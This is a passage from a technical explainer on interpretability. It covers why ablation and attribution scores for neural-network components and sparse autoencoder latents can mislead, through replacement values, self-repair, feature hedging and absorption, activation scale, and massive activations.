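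The method also works only for variables that can change in short steps, which excludes yes-or-no variables like pregnancy. When two variables are almost identical, even a short step in one can produce a combination of values that doesn't occur in the data. The largest test had ten variables, far fewer than the number of latents in an SAE. SAE latents are also often exactly zero, which causes another problem. If a latent is inactive on 95 percent of inputs and the analyst divides the inputs into twenty intervals of equal count, nineteen of them collapse to zero, and one long interval has to cover all of the latent's nonzero values.

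## What happens when correlated parts of a network are removed one at a time?

Ablation scores can be wrong in the same two ways as scores for correlated input variables. A component's score can be too high because the replacement value creates a combination of activations that the network never produces, or too low because another component does the same job. Both errors can occur in one experiment and partly cancel, so a plausible score doesn't rule them out.

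### What to put in a component's place

An ablation score depends on the value that replaces the component's activation. Suppose the activation is 4 on half the test prompts and 6 on the other half. The output rises by 1 for each unit of activation, and the loss is the squared change in the output.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which changes the output by 4 or 6, for an average loss of 26. Mean ablation uses the average activation, 5, for a loss of 1. Resample ablation uses the activation from a randomly chosen prompt. This value is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so the average loss is 2. Of the three, resample ablation is the most similar to permutation importance, and it shares the weakness that the new value is realistic by itself but may not fit the rest of the network's activations.

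*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words), explains why the first two numbers differ so much. Zero ablation removes both a component's average and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example, the average accounts for 25 of the 26. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

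Mean ablation can also make a component look important when its variation has no effect on the output. Suppose its activation is −1 or 1 equally often, and the next layer squares it. The output is 1 on every prompt. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, a value that never occurs, and so changes the output to 0. Resampling the activation from another prompt leaves the output at 1, so it correctly gives a score of zero.

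Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with the one from a prompt that differs from the original only in the information under study. In a common test, a model should complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the matched prompt has different names. The new activation stays consistent with most of the others, but someone has to write the matched prompts, and an auditor who doesn't yet know what triggers a hidden behaviour may not know what to change.

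### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give two reasons why an ablation can harm a model's predictions. The ablation deletes the information that the component carried about the prompt, which is what an importance score should measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation resampled from a sentence about Susan may make the model more likely to answer "Susan". The new value may also contradict the other activations, so that later layers process a combination that never occurred in training.

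Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E\big[\ell\big(f_a(x), f(x)\big)\big]$$

$f(x)$ is the model's normal prediction for prompt $x$, $f_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\ell$ is the loss between the two. The researcher usually starts with $a$ at the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

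No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is the average over the constants it might pick, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Since none of these replacements carries information about the individual prompt, Li and Janson attribute any extra loss from using one other than the best constant to false information. The best constant may still insert some false information, because every possible value might affect the later layers as information about the prompt would.

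The table compares the methods on GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. It shows how well each method's ranking of attention heads and other layers agreed with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, and the optimal-ablation effect as a share of each method's effect.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal effect as a share of this effect, median component |
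|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

By their argument, about 89 percent of the median component's zero-ablation score came from false information. The different rank correlations matter more to an auditor, because an error that inflated every score equally would leave the ranking unchanged. However, counterfactual ablation is also only an estimate, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement can still carry useful information about it.

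### Later tests of optimal ablation

Optimal ablation did less well in *MIB*, a benchmark in which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods for finding circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. They scored each connection by attribution and measured how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model, with 0 as the best score. On the names task in GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, mean ablation 0.29 and optimal ablation 0.30.

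The benchmark also used counterfactual ablation to evaluate the circuits, which gave that method an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. But in a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, counterfactual ablation scored lowest. The chance that a true connection outranked a false one was 0.73 with counterfactual ablation, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.78 with mean ablation. They also used a faster version of optimal ablation than Li and Janson's, because the full method is too slow on larger models. The results therefore give little reason to use optimal ablation instead of mean ablation when searching for circuits, but they don't show which is more accurate for a single component.

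The choice of replacement value sometimes doesn't affect which component ranks first. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their importance for recalling facts. The same group came first whether the researchers replaced activations with those from other prompts, with zeros or with the mean. But with only 24 large groups, far fewer scores are likely to be close to the top one than in a dictionary of thousands of latents, so the top rank is less likely to change.

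An auditor also has to choose which prompts to use when computing the mean or the optimal constant. Suppose a component has an activation of 5 on every health question and 0 on everything else, and this activation triggers a chatbot's bad answers. If the auditor averages over health questions only, the replacement value is also 5, so the component scores zero. An average over ordinary prompts would be close to 0, and using it would reveal the component's effect. Both scores are correct, but the first measures only the effect of differences in activation between health questions.

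### Checking for unnatural activations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the network's normal range. A software library for reward models, *reward-lens* (2026), tries to detect this. It records a component's activations on normal inputs and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It then measures how unusual a replacement $a$ is:

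$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

The library flags any value above 2. It labels a flagged intervention harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output, and harmless otherwise.

The threshold needs adjusting for large components. If activations follow a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, a typical one has a distance of about 28 by this formula. The check also covers only one component at a time, so it can miss a replacement that is typical by itself but inconsistent with the rest of the network. And a large effect may be real even when the activation is unusual. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) therefore tests such detectors on interventions where the researchers know whether the effect is misleading.

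### When either of two components is enough

Suppose components A and B both detect that a question is about health, and a later layer produces a bad answer if either is active. Removing only one of them changes nothing because the other still triggers the bad answer, so each gets an importance score of zero, even though removing both eliminates the bad answer.

This result depends on how the later layer combines the two signals. The table shows how far the output drops from 1 for three ways of combining them.

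| Rule in the later layer | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B carry identical information in all three rows, so correlation alone doesn't make the scores too low. The conditional scores for input variables fall because the analyst compares A with the information already available from B. Here the scores fall because the network has a built-in substitute that can take over without retraining.

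Attribution has the same problem. If the output is A + B, capped at 1, and both activations are 1, a small change in either has no effect, so the gradient and the attribution score are both zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient, and describes it as the main reason causal methods can support incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

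### Self-repair in language models

Self-repair occurs when later components of a network make up for some of the effect of an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and recorded the logit, or raw score, of the word the model had originally preferred. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

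Some of the self-repair came from later attention layers that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the score of the leading word but lowered it less after the ablation. An earlier hypothesis was that self-repair results from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

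*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct word's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from word to word, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction, so an auditor can't correct the scores by multiplying them all by a fixed factor.

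Perhaps 30 percent of the measured self-repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the remaining contributions become slightly larger after the division. For example, if the correct word has a logit of 10, a 2 percent fall in the divisor raises it by about 0.2. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where that head mattered most, the divisor fell 91 percent of the time with resampling and every time with zero ablation. The choice of replacement value can therefore affect the amount of self-repair as well as the false information it introduces.

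*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a ranking can miss. It revisits the names task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified three main heads that promote the correct name and eight backups. Removing all three main heads reduced the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

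### Backups or counterweights?

Researchers disagree about whether backup components switch on after an ablation or were already responding to the main component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that they were already responding. They gave four language models pairs of factual statements that differed in one fact and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the answers "true" and "false".

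Ahmad and colleagues then changed the signal in those neurons by controlled amounts and measured how much other components contributed to the answer. They tested 81 directions in the later layers, chosen because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. Of these, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the change. The contributions of 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the main signal, so the researchers call them counterweights. A counterweight that normally works against the answer does so less when the main signal weakens.

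This gives another reason to distrust zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint, 4, is neutral. Setting the activation to 0 pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does, instead of removing the signal. If the two activations were 4.5 and 3.5, zero would be eight times as far from neutral as the false statement's activation.

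Whether a counterweight makes an ablation score too low depends on which effect the score is meant to measure. Suppose a component adds 1 to an answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the component then lowers the score by 0.3, which is its correct total effect on the model but understates its direct contribution. If two components are each sufficient to produce the answer, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a total effect of zero. Their contribution can be measured only by removing both together.

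The evidence for proportional responses comes mainly from a single true-or-false task. On the names task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also responded proportionally. If this pattern holds more widely, an auditor could find backup components by slightly weakening a suspect component and watching what else changes. This test would miss a backup that switches on only below some threshold.

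Later layers also partly cancel earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's activations. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to push in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). A layer may therefore partly erase a latent found in the previous layer's output. The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so the many ablation studies on GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how other models respond.

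### Removing components in combination

Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing a known set of components $S$ first. The score of another component $u$ is the increase in its ablation effect:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ when } S \text{ is gone} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ when } S \text{ is present}$$

In the either-is-enough example, B scores 0 while A is present and 1 after A is removed, so its growth is 1. An irrelevant component scores 0 both times. Gong and colleagues proved that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component.

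In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for single ablation and 67 percent for the best of the other scores from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups. On twelve further tests of self-repair, the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12. The auditor must also choose a first set to remove, and if single ablation has given A and B a score of zero, there is no reason to start with either.

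A network has far too many components to test every combination, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) samples combinations when it breaks a model's weights into parts. For each input, it estimates which parts are unnecessary, then weakens or removes random combinations of them. It also searches for the combination that harms the output most. In the example, removing both A and B would show that they are not both unnecessary.

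Testing more connections together doesn't guarantee a better result, however. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the method that did best on average estimated the effect of each connection separately. A method that learned which connections to keep by removing many at once also did well.

### Correlated concepts can distort the latents

So far the components have been fixed, and only their scores have been wrong. With SAEs, correlations between concepts can also change what the latents represent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated concepts, an effect the paper calls feature hedging.

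The simplest model has two concepts and an SAE with a single latent. The first concept is present in 25 percent of inputs. The second appears in a fifth of those inputs and never without the first. Ideally the latent would represent only the first concept, but training minimizes the squared error in reconstructing the activations. A latent for the first concept alone has an average error of 0.05, because it misses the second concept in 5 percent of inputs. Mixing in about a quarter as much of the second concept reduces the error to 0.038.

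If the two concepts tend to occur apart, the latent includes a negative amount of the second one, and if they are independent, it includes none. Penalising the SAE more heavily for active latents can prevent hedging when two concepts have a weak positive correlation, but not when one implies the other.

To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. Old latents that contained parts of the missing concepts should shift along the directions of the new latents. In every SAE tested on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, the old latents shifted more along those directions than along random ones. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. When an auditor ablates a latent that contains part of another concept, the latent's score includes part of that concept's effect, even though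 its label may omit the concept.

### When a specific latent takes over from a general one

A wider SAE has less hedging but more feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, an SAE may have one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But the SAE can include "starts with S" in the direction of the "short" latent and switch the general latent off for that word. The reconstruction is equally good with one fewer active latent, so the penalty for active latents is lower.

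*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the usual measure of absorption with ten words that start with S. If other latents take over three of these words from the general "starts with S" latent, absorption is 30 percent. If all ten words had equal effects on the output, ablating the general latent would show only 70 percent of the concept's effect. A latent that had taken over the word "short" would score too high as a measure of that word, because removing it also removes "starts with S". In an audit, a deception latent could score zero on examples of tax fraud because a tax-fraud latent had absorbed them.

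Concepts can also merge in the other direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study when an SAE represents apples, bananas and pears with a single latent for fruit. Suppose $k$ such concepts are present at once, and what distinguishes each from the shared concept has size $\alpha$. Separate latents reconstruct everything but incur the penalty $\lambda$ for each of the $k$ active latents. One shared latent incurs it once but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper when the penalty exceeds

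$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three concepts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. In all 30 artificial test settings, the change occurred within 15 percent of the predicted value.

A lower penalty therefore reduces both kinds of absorption, but it leaves more latents active on each input, which makes the SAE harder to read. Another remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which requires its first few latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This encourages the first latents to represent general concepts wherever they apply. But Chanin and colleagues found that the small inner groups behave like narrow SAEs and show more hedging. Adjusting how much each group counts in training improved the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminated neither.

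*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training text to disrupt patterns of words that usually occur together. This reduced absorption in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

An auditor who must use an existing SAE can still check for absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a test that starts with a probe for the general concept. The researcher finds cases that the probe classifies correctly but the main latent misses, then looks for other active latents whose directions closely match the probe's. Ablating those latents together with the main one would give a better estimate of the concept's effect than any of their scores alone, although it would also remove the specific concepts they represent.

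## How does the size of activations distort importance rankings?

An importance score can depend on the units an analyst uses. Suppose a linear regression predicts people's weight, and each extra metre of height adds 80 kilograms to the prediction. If the analyst records height in centimetres, the coefficient falls from 80 to 0.8. The predictions stay the same, but height could drop from first place to last in a ranking by raw coefficients.

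In a penalised regression, the units can change the model itself. The lasso adds a penalty proportional to the size of each coefficient, and drops variables that don't improve the fit enough to offset their penalty. If height is measured in centimetres rather than metres, the same effect has a coefficient a hundredth as large, and so a hundredth of the penalty. The lasso may then keep height and drop a different variable.

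The usual remedy is to express each coefficient per standard deviation of its variable. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE latents this way when studying a classifier for treatment-resistant depression. They warn that a large coefficient may still have little effect on the output if correlated inputs offset one another, so they also checked how much the contributions cancelled.

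### Rescaling a unit inside a network

The same problem occurs inside networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a researcher multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, its activation becomes ten times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then cancels the change exactly. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives the general rule for a network with two layers of weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and biases $b_1$ and $b_2$:

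$$W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=\alpha W_2\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_1x+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}b_1\Big)+b_2$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 gives the example above. The table shows what happens to four measures for a unit with an activation of 2 and a single outgoing weight of 3.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient of the output | 3 | 0.3 |
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 6 |
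| Drop in output under zero ablation | 6 | 6 |

If a unit's activations are multiplied by a constant and its outgoing weights are divided by the same constant, the network computes the same function, so a score for the unit's role shouldn't change. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling units separately in this way can put a ranking by variance in any order, as long as no unit's variance is zero. Multiplying each variance by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weight vector removes the effect of rescaling.

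Many SAEs avoid this ambiguity by giving every latent a direction of length 1. But a large change in activation can have a small effect, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered models answering multiple-choice questions about social norms. One component of the steering direction had only 15.4 percent of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3 percent of its effect on which option letter the models favoured.

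Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, controlled for size by pairing latents whose directions pointed to a coherent set of words with other latents of matched size that were active at the same position. Ablating the first kind changed an associated word's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the second kind. The second kind may have had other effects, since the test measured only one word's logit.

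### A few enormous activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, these massive activations occur in only two dimensions, on the first token (a word or piece of a word) and on the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. They cause attention heads to concentrate on those tokens, which adds a nearly constant term to the attention layers' output.

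*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting these activations to zero severely harms a model, but replacing them with their averages does no significant harm because they are nearly constant.

Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 along some direction and all the others have 0. The variance along that direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$. If all the other directions together have a variance of 500, this one accounts for 95 percent of the total. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result, that a large enough activation on the first token makes one direction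 dominant.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the dominant direction held between about 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. This dominance develops during training. In the trained Pythia-160M, the direction's share rose from 5 percent at the embeddings to 93 percent a few layers later, while in copies with random weights it stayed at about 5 percent throughout.

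### Why the most important latents fail to recur

Delisle and Tan then trained several SAEs on each model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They ranked the latents by the effect of zero ablation on the model's next-word loss. A latent counted as recurring in another run if its cosine similarity to some latent in that run was at least 0.7. Important latents should recur more often than others, because the network and its data should determine them more strongly.

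| Model | Variance in the dominant direction (%) | All latents that recur (%) | Top 50 that recur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 46.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 66.2 | 39.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 62.9 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 62.4 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 49.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | at least 93 | 56 | 38 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
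| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 58.1 | 87.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 58.1 | 92.0 |

In seven of the ten models, the top 50 latents recurred less often than latents in general. On average, 47 of GPT-2's top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. The problem is limited to the top of the list, which is the part auditors read. GPT-2's top 300 recurred 60 percent of the time, and in every model, important latents were slightly more likely to recur when measured across the whole dictionary.

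The reason is that an SAE can represent the dominant direction in many ways. Let $v$ be that direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. Two latents can lean opposite ways along $u$:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$$

If both latents have an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their parts along $u$ cancel and they sum to exactly $a\,v$. This works for any choice of $u$ and almost any angle $\theta$. Most of the SAEs in the study were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents (here 64) active on each token. This limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations, so the training loss has no term that favors a single latent along $v$. Delisle and Tan proved that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct such a signal perfectly, and that two of these SAEs may have no similar latents.

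Each trained SAE had between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with the dominant direction, about 1 percent of its active dictionary. At most 2.6 percent of these recurred in another run. The latents rank highly because they partly cancel one another, and removing just one leaves some of the others' output uncancelled. For a pair with $a = 10$ and an angle of 80 degrees, removing either latent leaves a squared error of 829, but removing both leaves only 100. Nearly all of the 829 lies along $u$, where the original activation was zero.

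To check whether real SAEs behave this way, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latent. The high scores therefore mostly reflect false information that the ablation inserts. They correctly measure how much the SAE's reconstruction depends on the latent, but an auditor wants to know what the original network depends on.

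A score can pass the rescaling test and still have this problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by activation times gradient, only 12.5 percent of the top 50 recurred, and in Qwen none did. In GPT-2, mean ablation and resampling a latent's activation from all tokens each gave 4 percent. Resampling only where the latent was already active gave 83 percent in GPT-2, but only 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

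### How variance explained can hide a large error

Researchers often judge an SAE by the share of variance it explains. Let $w$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance, and let $e_v$, $e_{\text{rest}}$ and $e_{\text{total}}$ be the fractions of variance the SAE leaves unexplained along that direction, outside it and overall. Then

$$e_{\text{total}} = w\,e_v + (1-w)\,e_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it gives

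$$e_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{e_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

The reported error therefore understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. An SAE that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For GPT-2, the unexplained share is 0.4 percent overall and 14 percent outside the dominant direction.

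Most of what an auditor looks for is probably outside the dominant direction. On four tasks involving sentiment, topic and emotion, probes on GPT-2's activations averaged 80 percent accuracy with or without that direction. Probes that used only that direction reached 38 percent.

Some published SAEs are much less affected. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total error, but for Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total. Preprocessing explains part of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every token's activation to the same length, which stops massive activations from dominating. When Delisle and Tan evaluated one of these SAEs on the original activations, the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total.

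SAEs that explain most of the variance may not learn reproducible latents, even when they are trained on activations of equal length. Antal and colleagues rescaled their activations this way. Their SAEs explained over 99.7 percent of the variance, but only 53 percent of the latents with enough activations to compare appeared in at least two of three training runs.

### Removing the direction or changing the ranking

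Delisle and Tan's main correction is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE. For an activation $x$, measured from its average, the SAE is trained on

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

and the researcher adds the removed part back to the reconstruction before passing it to the network. The network needs that part: replacing it with its average in Qwen raised the next-word loss from 2.6 to 8.4. In the seven affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent.

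Removing the dominant direction also improved the reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in standard SAEs were at least slightly aligned with that direction. Removing it makes those latents available for other information. Reconstruction error outside that direction fell by 34 percent in Qwen, but by less than 5 percent in the other models.

An auditor with an existing SAE can instead filter latents out of the ranking. Delisle and Tan dropped every latent whose squared cosine similarity to the dominant direction was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the active dictionary. The table compares the corrections on GPT-2, with results from several sets of runs.

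| Correction | Top 50 that recur (%) | New SAE needed? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | no | |
| Remove the direction before training | 73.0 | yes | Cost of retraining |
| Filter the ranking | 77.5 | no | May drop a meaningful latent |
| Ignore the first position when ranking | 70.0 | no | Misses massive activations elsewhere |
| Penalise large activations | 94.9 | yes | Sensitive to training settings |

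Ignoring the first position works for GPT-2 because its massive activations occur mainly there. In Qwen, the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7 percent of the variance when that position is excluded.

The penalty adds the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. One latent along $v$ needs an activation of $a$, while the pair described earlier needs a total of $a/\cos\theta$, which is twice as much at 60 degrees. The loss is therefore lower with the single latent. In GPT-2, adding the penalty changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1 percent. But in a separate set of GPT-2 runs with slightly different training settings, a penalty of the same size switched off almost every latent.

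To test whether the corrected rankings also identify latents with a useful effect, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents from the top 50 of each ranking. The edit succeeded only if it worked when they changed the subject of the sentence and did nothing when they changed another noun. It never succeeded with standard rankings in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, but with filtered rankings it succeeded 9, 32 and 4 percent of the time, respectively. In Pythia-160M, it failed with every ranking. The correction evidently helps to find latents that affect behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that changing five of them will be enough.

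The problem also affects crosscoders, which reconstruct two sets of activations with one dictionary and can be used to compare a model before and after further training. In four comparisons using Pythia-1.4B, one of them between two training checkpoints, only 3 to 4 percent of the top 50 features recurred. Removing the dominant direction from both sets of activations raised this to between 83 and 93 percent.

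### Which models and autoencoders escape

The problem doesn't appear in the two Gemma models when researchers rank latents by zero ablation, and Pythia-70M shows no clear effect either way. The leading directions in these three models were the least dominant. The problem also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B's last layer, the leading direction accounts for only 11 percent of the variance, and 96 percent of the top 50 latents recurred without any correction. But the problem did appear in Gemma-2-9B when Delisle and Tan ranked its latents by activation times gradient, with only 16 percent of the top 50 recurring.

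The older SAE design that combines ReLU with a penalty on activation size avoided the distortion in every model tested, with 95 to 100 percent of the top 50 recurring. Three recent designs, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, were affected in all six models with a strongly dominant direction. For gated SAEs, the share of the top 50 that recurred ranged from 11 percent in GPT-2 to 99 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

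The older design reconstructs activations less accurately than TopK. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with about 60 active latents per token on GPT-2. The older design explained 83 percent of the variance, and TopK explained 89 percent. However, about 10 percent of TopK's latents were unstable, meaning that they appeared in at most 5 percent of other runs, while almost none of the older design's latents were.

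### What recurrence across runs can and cannot prove

Low recurrence also occurs below the top of a ranking. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE on Llama 3 8B appeared in runs with different seeds. They concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

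Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that stable latents, which recurred in at least 95 percent of runs, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Removing a random group of stable latents did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan, but both results can be true if a small set of unstable latents has very high ablation scores. A top-50 list selects such extreme latents, while a random group contains mostly typical ones.

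More training data makes SAEs agree on more latents, but only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) increased the training data for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B from 5 million to 50 million tokens. The share of latents that closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2 to 29 percent, although reconstruction was already close at the smaller sizes. They proved that two SAEs converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, all the best solutions contain the same latents. The cancelling pairs violate that condition, so more data alone can't make them unique.

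Recurrence is still a useful check against patterns that come from the SAE's random starting point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable. But a latent can recur in every run without affecting the behaviour under investigation. Runs with the same design and training data can also share errors, such as mixing two correlated concepts into one latent.

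A latent that fails to recur across runs may still carry a real signal. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. Across runs, the SAEs found much the same plane but divided it differently, so latents for those 20 features recurred only about a quarter of the time. Unstable latents in GPT-2 also occupied similar regions from one run to the next. If an auditor discards every latent that fails to recur, a real signal spread over such a region could disappear from the list. Ablating the whole region would test for that signal without depending on how one SAE divided it.

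## Do simple, common or early-learned features look more important than they are?

In neural networks, features that are simple, common or learned early often account for more of the variation in activations than other features the network computes just as accurately. A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject. Any method that treats variance as importance will overrate these features. An auditor can't fix the ranking by removing them because, unlike many latents aligned with dominant activation directions, they carry information that the network uses.

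### Two features learned equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of the same input, each through its own output. The features were statistically independent and each determined one output, so they had the same role in the network's behaviour. To see how strongly a layer represented feature $f$, the researchers used linear regression to predict the layer's activations from the feature's value. The share of variance explained is

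$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert \phi(x) - \hat{\phi}_f(x)\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation on input $x$, measured from its average, and $\hat{\phi}_f(x)$ is the regression's prediction.

In the basic experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one of these digits. The hard feature was 1 when an odd number of four other digits were ones, and 0 otherwise. The network learned to output both features perfectly on inputs it had not seen. Yet the follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent.

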